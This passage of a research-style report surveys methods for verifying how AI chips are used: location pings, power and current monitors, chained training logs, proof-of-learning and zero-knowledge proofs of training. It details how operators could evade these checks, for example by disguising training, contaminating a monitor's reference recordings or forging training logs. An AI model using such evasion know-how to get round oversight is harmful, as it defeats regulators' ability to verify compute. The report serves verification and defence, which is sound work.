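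A chip in an approved location may still be used by the wrong customer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, consider remote access through the cloud an easier route than smuggling. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. Nvidia has promised to apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide, but those rules depend on cloud companies knowing their customers.

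A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is computing. Fleet Intelligence collects the kind of telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari used to classify workloads, but Nvidia offers it to customers for maintenance. If an AI company has promised to pace its training, a location check could at most help show that all its chips are in data centres that a verifier knows about.

An operator can also attack the check itself. Voltgrid News reports that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. The speed of light limits how far away the responding device can be, but only the key shows that the device is the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key. They propose instead identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype recognised GPUs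 with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

### Trusting the seller

Fleet Intelligence moves part of the measurement from the operator to Nvidia, which has its own interest in the result. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether or not someone later smuggles it to China, and strict checks could drive customers away. Nvidia also designs the chips, runs the servers that time the messages and hosts the portal that receives the data. If it overlooked a discrepancy, BIS would have to find the problem through its own inspections and intelligence.

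Nvidia has not answered this objection directly. It plans to publish the source code of the program that customers install, which would let outsiders check what the program sends. This should reassure operators worried about spying, but it would not let a regulator check what Nvidia does with the data afterwards. Nvidia has also created a board committee on national security and export controls, and a chief compliance officer post that reports to the chief executive and the board. These may help, but Nvidia is still supervising itself.

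When MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company avoided the question and called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). But 450,000 chips would be 45 times as many as the 10,000-chip cluster that could cross the EU's compute threshold in a month. They are probably scattered among many buyers, though, which makes them less useful for training a single model.

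Still, the arrangement is better than relying on the operator's word alone. The operator and Nvidia have different interests, and Nvidia risks tougher regulation if its checks miss a large smuggling ring. Site visits by BIS would also give the government some readings that Nvidia did not supply.

### Location checks in US law

No US law yet requires these checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export and oblige exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). In November 2026, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

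Bot Mutiny reports that the draft would let companies choose among facility inspections, company attestations and pings. "Attestations" here probably means formal declarations by the company, not cryptographic attestation. If so, the company would again control the measurement. The CAIS Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would hold the location data.

Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, came out against the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Bot Mutiny. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence less than three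 weeks later, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least in a basic form.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. This would turn a measurement into a way to control whether the chip runs. The Chip Security Act does not go that far, because its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch.

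## Power and current meters outside the chip

Telemetry and location checks both depend on something inside the chip, either its counters or its secret key. A verifier who owns a meter on the power supply can measure the electricity used for computing without relying on either of these, or on any other hardware or software the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that such meters would suit existing data centres, because a technician could clamp one around an input cable and secure it against tampering.

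The operator still controls which jobs run, when they run, and the equipment that delivers the power, so even an accurate reading needs interpretation. So far, power readings look like poor evidence of how much a chip computed but much better evidence of what kind of work it did.

### Where the meter goes

A building's meter covers everything on the site, including cooling and lighting. A rack's meter covers the servers in one cabinet. A probe on a GPU's power cable covers only that GPU, and it can miss some of the current because the GPU may also draw power through the slot that connects it to the server.

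Meters farther from the chip give less detail. Researchers have sampled the current in a GPU's cable 10 million times a second, while Kimpson and colleagues expect a meter on a rack or building to take about ten readings a second. Power supplies have also smoothed out the fastest changes by there, and other machines on the same supply dilute the remaining signal. But one building meter can cover thousands of chips, and nobody has to open a server to install it.

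### What operators already report

Some building-level energy figures already exist. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. They measure the total where the supply enters the data centre, and the computing equipment's share at the uninterruptible power supplies, which keep servers running through a power cut. They must also keep a record of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years.

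The reports go into a European database. The European Commission can read every site's figures and national governments can read those from their own territory, but both must keep them confidential. The public sees only national and EU totals, on the Commission's online dashboard. More may become public from 2027, when individual data centres would display sustainability labels under a rating scheme that the Commission proposed in September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). Both initiatives concern energy and water rather than computation.

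An annual energy figure puts a loose upper limit on computation. If 10 megawatts can run roughly 10,000 H100s, a site at the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold can run about 500. At 40% of peak speed, 500 H100s would need about 19 months to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The energy rules therefore probably cover any single EU site that could reach 10²⁵ operations within a year on H100s, although newer chips do more computation per watt.

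The same figure gives very little information about what happened under the ceiling. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts all year uses about 88 gigawatt-hours. The 29-day training run that crosses the EU threshold would account for about 7 gigawatt-hours (8%). The annual total would be the same if the operator had spent those 29 days serving customers. The operator also supplies the figure from its own meters.

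### How much was computed

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work could still have taken place if a verifier had its own meter and knew the exact energy total. Their measure, β (beta), is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power trace cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could have computed in the same period by running the declared type of work at full speed.

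The calculation starts from an energy budget:

measured energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

Overhead is the power the machine draws without computing anything, such as through leakage in its circuits. The verifier reads the left side from the meter and gets the number of declared operations from the operator. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. The verifier can only estimate ranges for the two energy costs and the overhead, and β takes the values in those ranges that allow the most hidden operations. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

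Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in AI models, on an Nvidia A100 in 60 variations. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a roughly 25-fold range. Most of this variation came from the number format. With everything else equal, 32-bit numbers used the most energy per operation, about 13 times as much as 8-bit integers, which used the least. The values of the numbers changed energy use by a further factor of nearly two. A few high-energy operations can therefore use as much energy as many low-energy ones, and the meter gives the same reading in both cases.

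If a machine could do 100 units of work in the period, the worst-case β of 1.16 means that the energy total cannot rule out 116 hidden units. The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42 units. Uncertainty about how much energy those 42 units use allows for about 90 hidden units, and uncertainty about the overhead allows for another 26. The hidden work can exceed 100 units because a unit is a quantity of operations in the declared format, here 16-bit numbers, and the A100 can process 8-bit integers twice as fast. If the declared work fully occupied the machine, β would be zero because there would be no time for hidden work.

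Even this worst case assumes that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. Confirming it narrows the range of energy per declared operation from 25-fold to twofold, but the hidden work could still be in another format.

The figure of 116 may also be too pessimistic, because it sets every unknown to its worst value at once, and a real chip may not be able to reach all those values together. To test how much undeclared work could be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule and ran it on a second A100. The chip did 41 units of undeclared work while its energy use stayed within what the declaration allowed. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 41 and 116 units.

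More information helps a great deal. In the table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or can assume | Hidden work it cannot exclude, out of 100 units |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-executing it at the same clock speed | 34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 7.1 |
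| The chip's overhead was that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 5.9 |

The last row's β of 0.059 would be a useful limit, but its conditions are hard to meet. Nobody has a deployable way to check a chip's clock speed without trusting the operator, though an antenna beside the rack might be able to detect it. Without the clock speed, re-execution leaves the figure at about 100 units. The calculation also assumes that energy measurements on the verifier's chips carry over to the operator's chips to within a few percent. Kimpson and colleagues found agreement within 2–3% among A100s but did not test other chip models.

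A less ambitious assumption may be more useful in practice. A verifier that cares only about hidden training of a frontier model can probably assume 16-bit numbers, because Kimpson and colleagues don't consider 8-bit integers viable for that. This alone reduces the worst case from 116 units to 66.

All these figures come from A100s, whose energy use Kimpson and colleagues read from the chip's internal counter rather than an external meter. That was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so the researchers allowed for an error of 5%. A meter on the power feed would have its own error and would also pick up cooling and losses in the power supply, all of which would make β larger. The researchers also could not control the clock speed, and an operator who could would have more room to cheat than the experiments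 suggest.

The 10,000-chip cluster that could cross the EU threshold in 29 days would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time at full speed. If the 41% from the constructed schedule carried over to such a cluster, about 10²⁵ operations could be hidden within a month's energy total, enough to reach the threshold a second time. However, the hidden operations in the experiment used 8-bit integers, so they do not translate directly into a trained model.

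### What kind of work ran

The other approach is to look at how the current changes from moment to moment rather than at the total. In their September 2026 study, Gargiulo and Kulp clipped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current through their magnetic field, around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 1,610 five-second traces. Of these, 930 were of ordinary work by 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. In the other 680, they disguised training as inference.

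Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The most recognisable part of training was the optimizer update at the end of each training step, when the chip writes new values for the model's parameters. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip draws less current than during the heavy arithmetic before and after it. When they reduced the sampling rate from about 10 million samples per second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

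Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, each time using a classifier that had not been trained on the disguise being tested. The classifier detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three of them. For the fourth, which updates only a small part of the model, it detected 48–88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in current during an optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. In the examples they report, the disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

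Like the telemetry classifier, this one needs examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't need examples of training. The operator declares everything the GPU will do, the verifier records what that work looks like in the supply current, and the monitor flags anything different.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, again with a Rogowski coil. The declared work was inference and idling. Inference has two phases, reading the user's prompt and generating the answer, and Kimpson recorded each separately. The monitor divides the current into five-second windows and reduces each to 25 statistics. It then scores each window with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random points. An unusual window is separated from the rest after fewer splits than a typical one,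 which gives it a high score. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. For a more realistic test, Kimpson ran it on a separate day of recordings in which episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, interrupted the declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

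The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only about half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but over so short a period the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day across 10,000 GPUs.

An alarm means that the GPU did something undeclared, which need not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran non-AI programs, which was correct because nobody had declared them. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The method works only if the operator can declare everything the GPU will run in advance, and a company that serves many models to many customers would have a long list.

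Kimpson used one small model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. Kimpson also did not include the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

### The reference recording

The monitor compares new readings with recordings of declared work, so it can be no more reliable than those recordings. The verifier makes them on the operator's GPU while the operator controls what the GPU is doing. Kimpson therefore tested what happens when the recordings are incomplete or deliberately misleading.

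An inspector would quickly notice some mistakes. When the recordings contained answer generation but no idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

Other mistakes go unnoticed. The monitor needs one set of recordings to learn from and another to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson included idling in the second set but not the first, the unfamiliar idle recordings pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

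A dishonest operator could cause the same kind of failure by training while the verifier is making its recordings. Once training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor detected none of the best-disguised training. When training made up 7% of the recordings the monitor learned from, it no longer detected an ordinary training run that updated the whole model.

Kimpson mainly recommends that inspectors witness the reference recording and make sure the operator cannot train during it. They should also spread it over several days, because a reference from four minutes of a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same workload on other days. Afterwards they can test the monitor by running some training on purpose. The monitor with the misplaced idle recordings flagged only 0.17% of known training, so one such test would have exposed the problem. But ordinary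 training is easy to recognise, and a monitor that detects it may still miss disguised training, so the test has to resemble the hidden work the inspectors are worried about.

Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem when they verify nuclear warheads by comparing each one with a template. Kimpson notes that the hard part is showing that the template is authentic.

### Why the two results are compatible

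The current in a cable can reveal five seconds of hidden training, while a month's energy total might leave room for an entire hidden model, because the two methods use different information. The β calculation adds up all the energy and discards the timing. Kimpson's monitor uses the timing but cannot estimate energy use, because its probe does not register steady current and none of its 25 statistics depends on how large the current is.

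Each method could therefore detect some hidden work that the other misses. An operator who ran twice the declared amount of inference would probably not set off Kimpson's monitor, because the extra work would look like the declared work, but the energy total might reveal it. Conversely, hidden work may have a recognisable pattern even when the energy total is consistent with the declaration. Nobody has yet combined the two methods on the same chip, and Kimpson did not test the monitor on the schedule that hid 41 units in the β experiment.

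Kimpson and colleagues think the timing could also help with quantity. Chips cannot change their power draw arbitrarily fast, so a verifier who modelled such limits could probably rule out some of the hidden work that would be consistent with the total alone.

### From one GPU to a building

For a large cluster, a verifier may prefer one meter where power enters the building over thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses simulated data to examine whether this could work.

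An optimizer update on a single chip is too brief for a building meter to detect. But when thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then exchange results together, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power falls by around 30% during each exchange, so the whole building's consumption rises and falls regularly. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, at least in the simulation, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

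The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so standard tests for a fixed frequency miss it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and searches for a path across the frames that follows strong frequencies without large jumps. The path is continuous for training but breaks into scattered fragments for inference.

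At a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over one second, detection fell to 32%, because the averaging cancelled out the rhythm. An annual total like the one in the EU's database therefore can't be used to detect training this way, even if it comes from an accurate meter.

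Seven of the eight simulated disguises rarely worked. The most effective version of the eighth hid training in 73% of windows, but a frontier run lasts for weeks, so weak evidence from many windows can be combined. After one day, a test that did this had caught 87% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. The disguise also increased the computation needed for training. In a small experiment on a real GPU, a model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more to reach the same quality. It is unknown whether frontier models would need a similar increase.

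Several things would have to happen before a verifier could rely on this:

- Somebody has to measure a real cluster. Kimpson and colleagues took the training part of their simulation from published measurements, but they designed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They plan a study with many GPUs and an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.
- The verifier has to learn what the building looks like when nobody is training. Bulk inference jobs and the chips' own power management can produce similar rhythms. The verifier would need recordings from a period that it knows was free of training, which brings back the problem of the honest reference.
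- Inspectors have to know what equipment is between the meter and the chips. Batteries could smooth out the rhythm, and an operator may install them for the sake of the power grid anyway. The verifier could respond with another meter between the batteries and the chips.
- The rules have to allow for permitted training. The method finds a rhythm but cannot tell whether it belongs to a small, legal run or a large, forbidden one. To estimate a run's size the verifier would have to use its energy, with all the uncertainty of β. Nobody has worked out β for more than one chip.

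The method also looks only for training in which the chips work in sync at roughly the expected pace. The simulations did not cover training that departs from this pattern.

### What sensors and installation would cost

None of these studies estimates the cost of a monitoring system. The instruments are ordinary laboratory equipment (a commercial current probe and a digital oscilloscope), and the building method needs only a modest power meter.

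Monitoring every GPU in a cluster of 10,000 would take 10,000 probes, unless one probe can cover several GPUs, which Kimpson did not test. At Kimpson's rate of about 200,000 samples per second, each probe would produce about 35 gigabytes a day, or 345 terabytes for the cluster. The verifier could avoid storing most of this by calculating the 25 statistics next to the probe and keeping only those. A building meter taking two readings a second would produce less than a megabyte a day.

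Labour may well cost more than equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp say external probes require physical access, protection against tampering, and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. Inspectors would also have to witness the reference recordings, repeat them whenever the declared work changes, and investigate alarms.

The probes would take up none of an honest operator's computing time, but they could expose its secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the structure of neural networks, their parameters, and even users' text. An AI company would have good reason to ask who keeps the recordings. It would probably object less to a meter at the building's power input, where the signals of thousands of chips are mixed together.

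## Training logs that can be checked afterwards

Meters outside the chip can show that a cluster was training, but not which model it trained, on what data, or for how long in total. The operator's own records contain all of this, but the operator can edit them. Cryptography makes later edits detectable with almost no overhead, but checking that the records were true in the first place is much harder.

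### Chaining the entries

A log becomes tamper-evident if each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it. The operator computes the fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint and immediately sends it to an outsider, such as a regulator. The regulator cannot read the entry from its fingerprint, so the log can stay confidential. (Each entry should include some random characters, or the regulator could guess its contents and test the guesses.)

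Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips trains a model for three days, and the operator logs 240,000 GPU-hours each day. Two months later, the operator changes the second entry to 140,000 to make the run look smaller. The fingerprints in this table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Fingerprint sent that day | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: 240,000 GPU-hours | 7c1e | 7c1e |
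| Day 2: 240,000 GPU-hours, later changed to 140,000 | 90ab | 51f8 |
| Day 3: 240,000 GPU-hours | e44d | d07b |

When the regulator asks for the log and recomputes the fingerprints, the first mismatch is on day 2. Nobody touched the day 3 entry, but it doesn't match either because its fingerprint depends on day 2's. Deleting or inserting an entry would break the chain in the same way. The regulator learns where the edit was but not what the original entry contained.

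The chain exposes changes to the log only if someone other than the operator holds the fingerprints. An operator that kept them to itself could change day 2, recompute the fingerprints from there on and present a consistent log. Even with regular deliveries, the operator can rewrite whatever it has logged since it last sent a fingerprint, so more frequent deliveries leave less of the log open to change.

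Even then, the chain shows only that the log has not changed. If the operator had written 140,000 on the day itself, every fingerprint would still match. The operator could also leave out a job or a second cluster.

### Re-running part of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check whether a training log is true. The method was intended for ownership disputes, in which a company needs to prove that it trained a model and did not steal it, and for customers who train models on rented machines.

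Training changes a model's parameters in a long series of steps, each using a small batch of data. In one scheme, the trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. It also records its settings, which data it used at each step, and a fingerprint of that data, so that it cannot make up a suitable dataset later. A verifier then reruns the training between some of the checkpoints.

For the model with 100 billion parameters in the EU example, one checkpoint takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the operator saved a checkpoint every thousand steps of a million-step training run, it would have to keep 1,000 checkpoints, or 200 terabytes. Repeating the training exactly also requires the optimizer's internal values, which can make each checkpoint several times larger. Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage, but each segment then takes longer to re-run.

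Re-running 10 of those 1,000 segments would take 1% of the original computation, or about seven hours on the cluster that trained for 29 days. If half the segments were false, a random sample of 10 would almost certainly include a false one. If only 10 were false, the chance would be about 10%, and raising it to 90% would mean re-running about 200 segments, a fifth of the training run. Re-running a small random sample can therefore expose a log that is mostly invented, but it would probably miss a short falsified passage.

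Jia and colleagues tried to make a small sample more informative by re-running the segments in which the parameters changed most. Honest training tends to make small updates, so they expected a forger's shortcuts to produce large jumps.

Even with an accurate log, repeating a training run doesn't reproduce its results exactly, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits large sums among many small processors, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. The resulting differences grow over many training steps.

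The verifier therefore has to accept a result that is close enough. The right tolerance depends on the hardware, model, settings and segment length, so Jia and colleagues calibrate it before verification starts. They also suggest that the law could fix an acceptable range. But any tolerance gives a forger some room, so a regulator would have to show that an operator couldn't do anything useful within it.

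The log also has to show which parameters training started from. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to check that the initial parameters look random. If the operator started from an existing model, that model needs a valid log of its own. Without these checks, an operator could start its log late and leave out most of the computation, much as it could import earlier results into Petrie and Aarne's compute meter.

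### How the first scheme failed

Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced forged logs that passed verification, using less computation than training the model would take. This refuted the earlier claim by Jia and colleagues that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training.

Jia then worked on a second critique, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). It found that some of the earlier attacks were hard to reproduce or worked only against weak verification settings, but it also introduced attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. It concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how deep learning models train. Adjusting the tolerance or re-running more segments would therefore not be enough to guarantee security.

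These attacks concern someone who has a finished model and wants a false history for it. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a regulator faces a more difficult opponent. A thief forges a log to avoid the cost of training, but an operator that has broken a rule has already trained the model, knows the true log, and may be willing to spend as much again on a false one. Shavit calls the stronger guarantee a regulator needs "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves it as an open problem.

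Shavit suggests ways to make forgery harder in the meantime. The operator could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which parameters will result. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data as it goes. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that an operator would have to commit to a false log without knowing how they would test it.

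Confidentiality is another problem, since re-execution needs the model and the data. Shavit proposes a small "trusted cluster" that both sides have accepted, with no outside connection. The operator first gives the verifier only fingerprints of its training log. The operator later loads the real files onto the cluster, which checks them against the fingerprints, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether the results matched.

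### Matching the log to the chips

Even a perfect check of the log would not reveal a training run that the operator never logged. Shavit's main contribution is to tie the logs to traces on the chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware would pause its work, copy the part of the model in its memory to the operator's storage, and keep a fingerprint of the copy. The timing must be random because an operator that knew the schedule could load other parameters just beforehand.

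Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips for fingerprints and signs of tampering. For each fingerprint they found, the operator would have to supply a training log that leads to the fingerprinted parameters. One suspicious chip is enough to expose a run, so the inspectors would not have to examine many.

Shavit gives an example of an operator with 100,000 H100s. Suppose it carries out 1.27 × 10²⁶ forbidden operations over a year:

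- At full speed, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs about 4,030 chips, or 4% of the operator's total.
- Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that it saves at least one in a 30-day inspection period is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%.
- One randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.0403 × 0.95 = 3.8% chance of containing evidence.
- The chance that *n* inspections all miss is (1 − 0.038)ⁿ, which falls below 10% at about 60 inspections.

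Five inspections a month would therefore give a 90% chance of catching the run. Using more chips to finish sooner wouldn't help the operator much. If it used all 100,000, it could finish in 15 days, but then every chip the inspectors picked would have taken part.

Smaller runs require more inspections. For a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold, the same operator would need 771 inspections a year. Shavit also estimates that detecting a run of about this size anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would require 232 inspectors if each can examine 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would roughly double with the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's more recent count.

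These calculations cover only the operations beyond the legal limit, because a snapshot from before that point can't show that a run broke the limit. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A stricter regulator could set its detection threshold at half the legal limit, but this would require more inspections.

The assumptions about the chips are harder to meet. Someone would have to write the snapshot firmware, and the chips would have to reject any other version. Many chips already on the market lack the security features this requires. Shavit also found no simple way for the firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Rahman and Tajdari's later telemetry results suggest that telling these workloads apart may be easier than it looked in 2023, at least when the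 readings are genuine.

### Testing whether the model saw the data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for checks that don't depend entirely on re-running the training. They define a "proof-of-training-data" as a protocol for convincing a verifier of which data produced a model.

One test of a training log uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to data it has just seen. The model predicts those examples a little better than comparable examples it hasn't seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. The verifier can load a checkpoint and measure how well the model predicts the data the operator says it used just before that checkpoint. If the advantage is missing, the operator probably used something else. This test needs only the forward pass, which takes about a third of the computation needed to train on the same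 data.

They also worked out how an operator could commit to the random seed for its training run, which fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. This leaves a forger much less freedom to search for a convenient starting point. In experiments, their procedures caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only known attacks and does not prove security. Proof-of-learning also looked safe until researchers attacked it. The overfitting test is also better at showing that the declared data were in the training set than at showing that nothing else was. A regulator worried about a small amount of dangerous undeclared data would need evidence that nothing else was included.

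### Proving the training without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that the operator followed a declared training procedure, without revealing the model or the training data. The verifier could check this without repeating the training or requiring the operator to put its files on a trusted cluster.

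Producing such a proof takes a lot of computation, because software must translate every arithmetic operation into equations and then show that the operator has values that satisfy all of them. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg et al., 2023) reports how long this took for logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. For a model with about 1,000 parameters trained on 262,144 records, the proof took a little over an hour to produce, excluding preparation that did not depend on the data, and about half a minute to check.

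Later systems handle larger models but not whole training runs. The proposal *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes one, zkDL, that works for image models with tens of millions of parameters. Another, VeriLoRA, works for a language model with 13 billion parameters, but only for a form of fine-tuning that changes a small set of added parameters. Each fine-tuning step takes about 250 seconds to prove on an A100, so a short run of 1,000 steps would take about three days. Proving which model produced an answer is easier than proving how the model was trained, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) covers recent work on the easier problem.

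For frontier training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. At that rate, the 29-day run that crosses the EU threshold would take the same cluster about 40,000 years. The older systems also use exact integer arithmetic, whereas GPUs round, so these systems prove a slightly different computation from the one the chip performed.

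Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that a verifier can avoid most of this cost by proving only small random samples of the training. Their design combines most of the ideas above:

1. Before training, the operator publishes fingerprints of the model's design, its initial parameters and its dataset. It then proves that it can carry out one real training step on examples that the auditor picks at random from that dataset.
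2. During training, the chips compute fingerprints of intermediate results at every layer and every step, and the operator publishes them as a chained log. An outsider's device separately records the traffic between servers, so that the operator can't simply invent a consistent set of fingerprints.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The operator repeats that step from stored parameters and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the chosen entries are correct and match the published fingerprints.

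The auditor would check 4,605 entries in a result that may contain many millions. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 10²⁰. If only 0.01% were wrong, the chance of catching at least one would be 37%. It is unclear whether an operator could gain anything from such sparse changes.

Each proof could include a running total of operations. If the operator had committed to a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, it could not produce a valid proof for a step that took the total past that limit. This would replace the self-reported number in the EU's rules with one that an outsider could check, at least for the logged run.

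Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost would come from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, this slowed training by 1.6–8.2%. Exact repeatability would also remove the need for a tolerance when comparing results, which is useful for ordinary re-execution too.

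The estimate is probably optimistic for the model they chose. It applies when each chip works through whole layers, but Meta also split individual layers among chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that existing ways to make that arrangement reproducible cut communication speed between chips by 64–89%, and they propose writing new software to avoid this.

They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has demonstrated this. They presumably mean in the GPU's own arithmetic, since the earlier systems they cite proved training steps for larger models using integer arithmetic. If it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

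The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Developers increasingly depend on reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts designs for their best models, so the first version of the system could cover only the initial part of a frontier model's training, or none of it.

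Flaws in the software that checks a proof can also make the proof unreliable. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a critical flaw that their AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, one of the systems for producing such proofs. It would have let a dishonest party forge the result of a particular cryptographic check. The flaw was in the library rather than in the proof system itself, and OpenVM's developers have fixed it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a different system as their reference, which would need the same scrutiny.

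For now, re-execution seems the more practical choice. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design based on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring, which zero-knowledge proofs would replace if they became viable. Even the near-term tools are unfinished. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

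### A ledger for all of a company's compute

The methods so far examine one training run at a time, but a promise to slow down AI research covers everything a company does with its chips, including thousands of small experiments. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed addressing this with a ledger of all the company's computing.

Every job gets an entry with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time it ran. The other details depend on the kind of work:

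| Kind of work | What else the company logs |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, which AI agent started it, and which jobs and agents it started |
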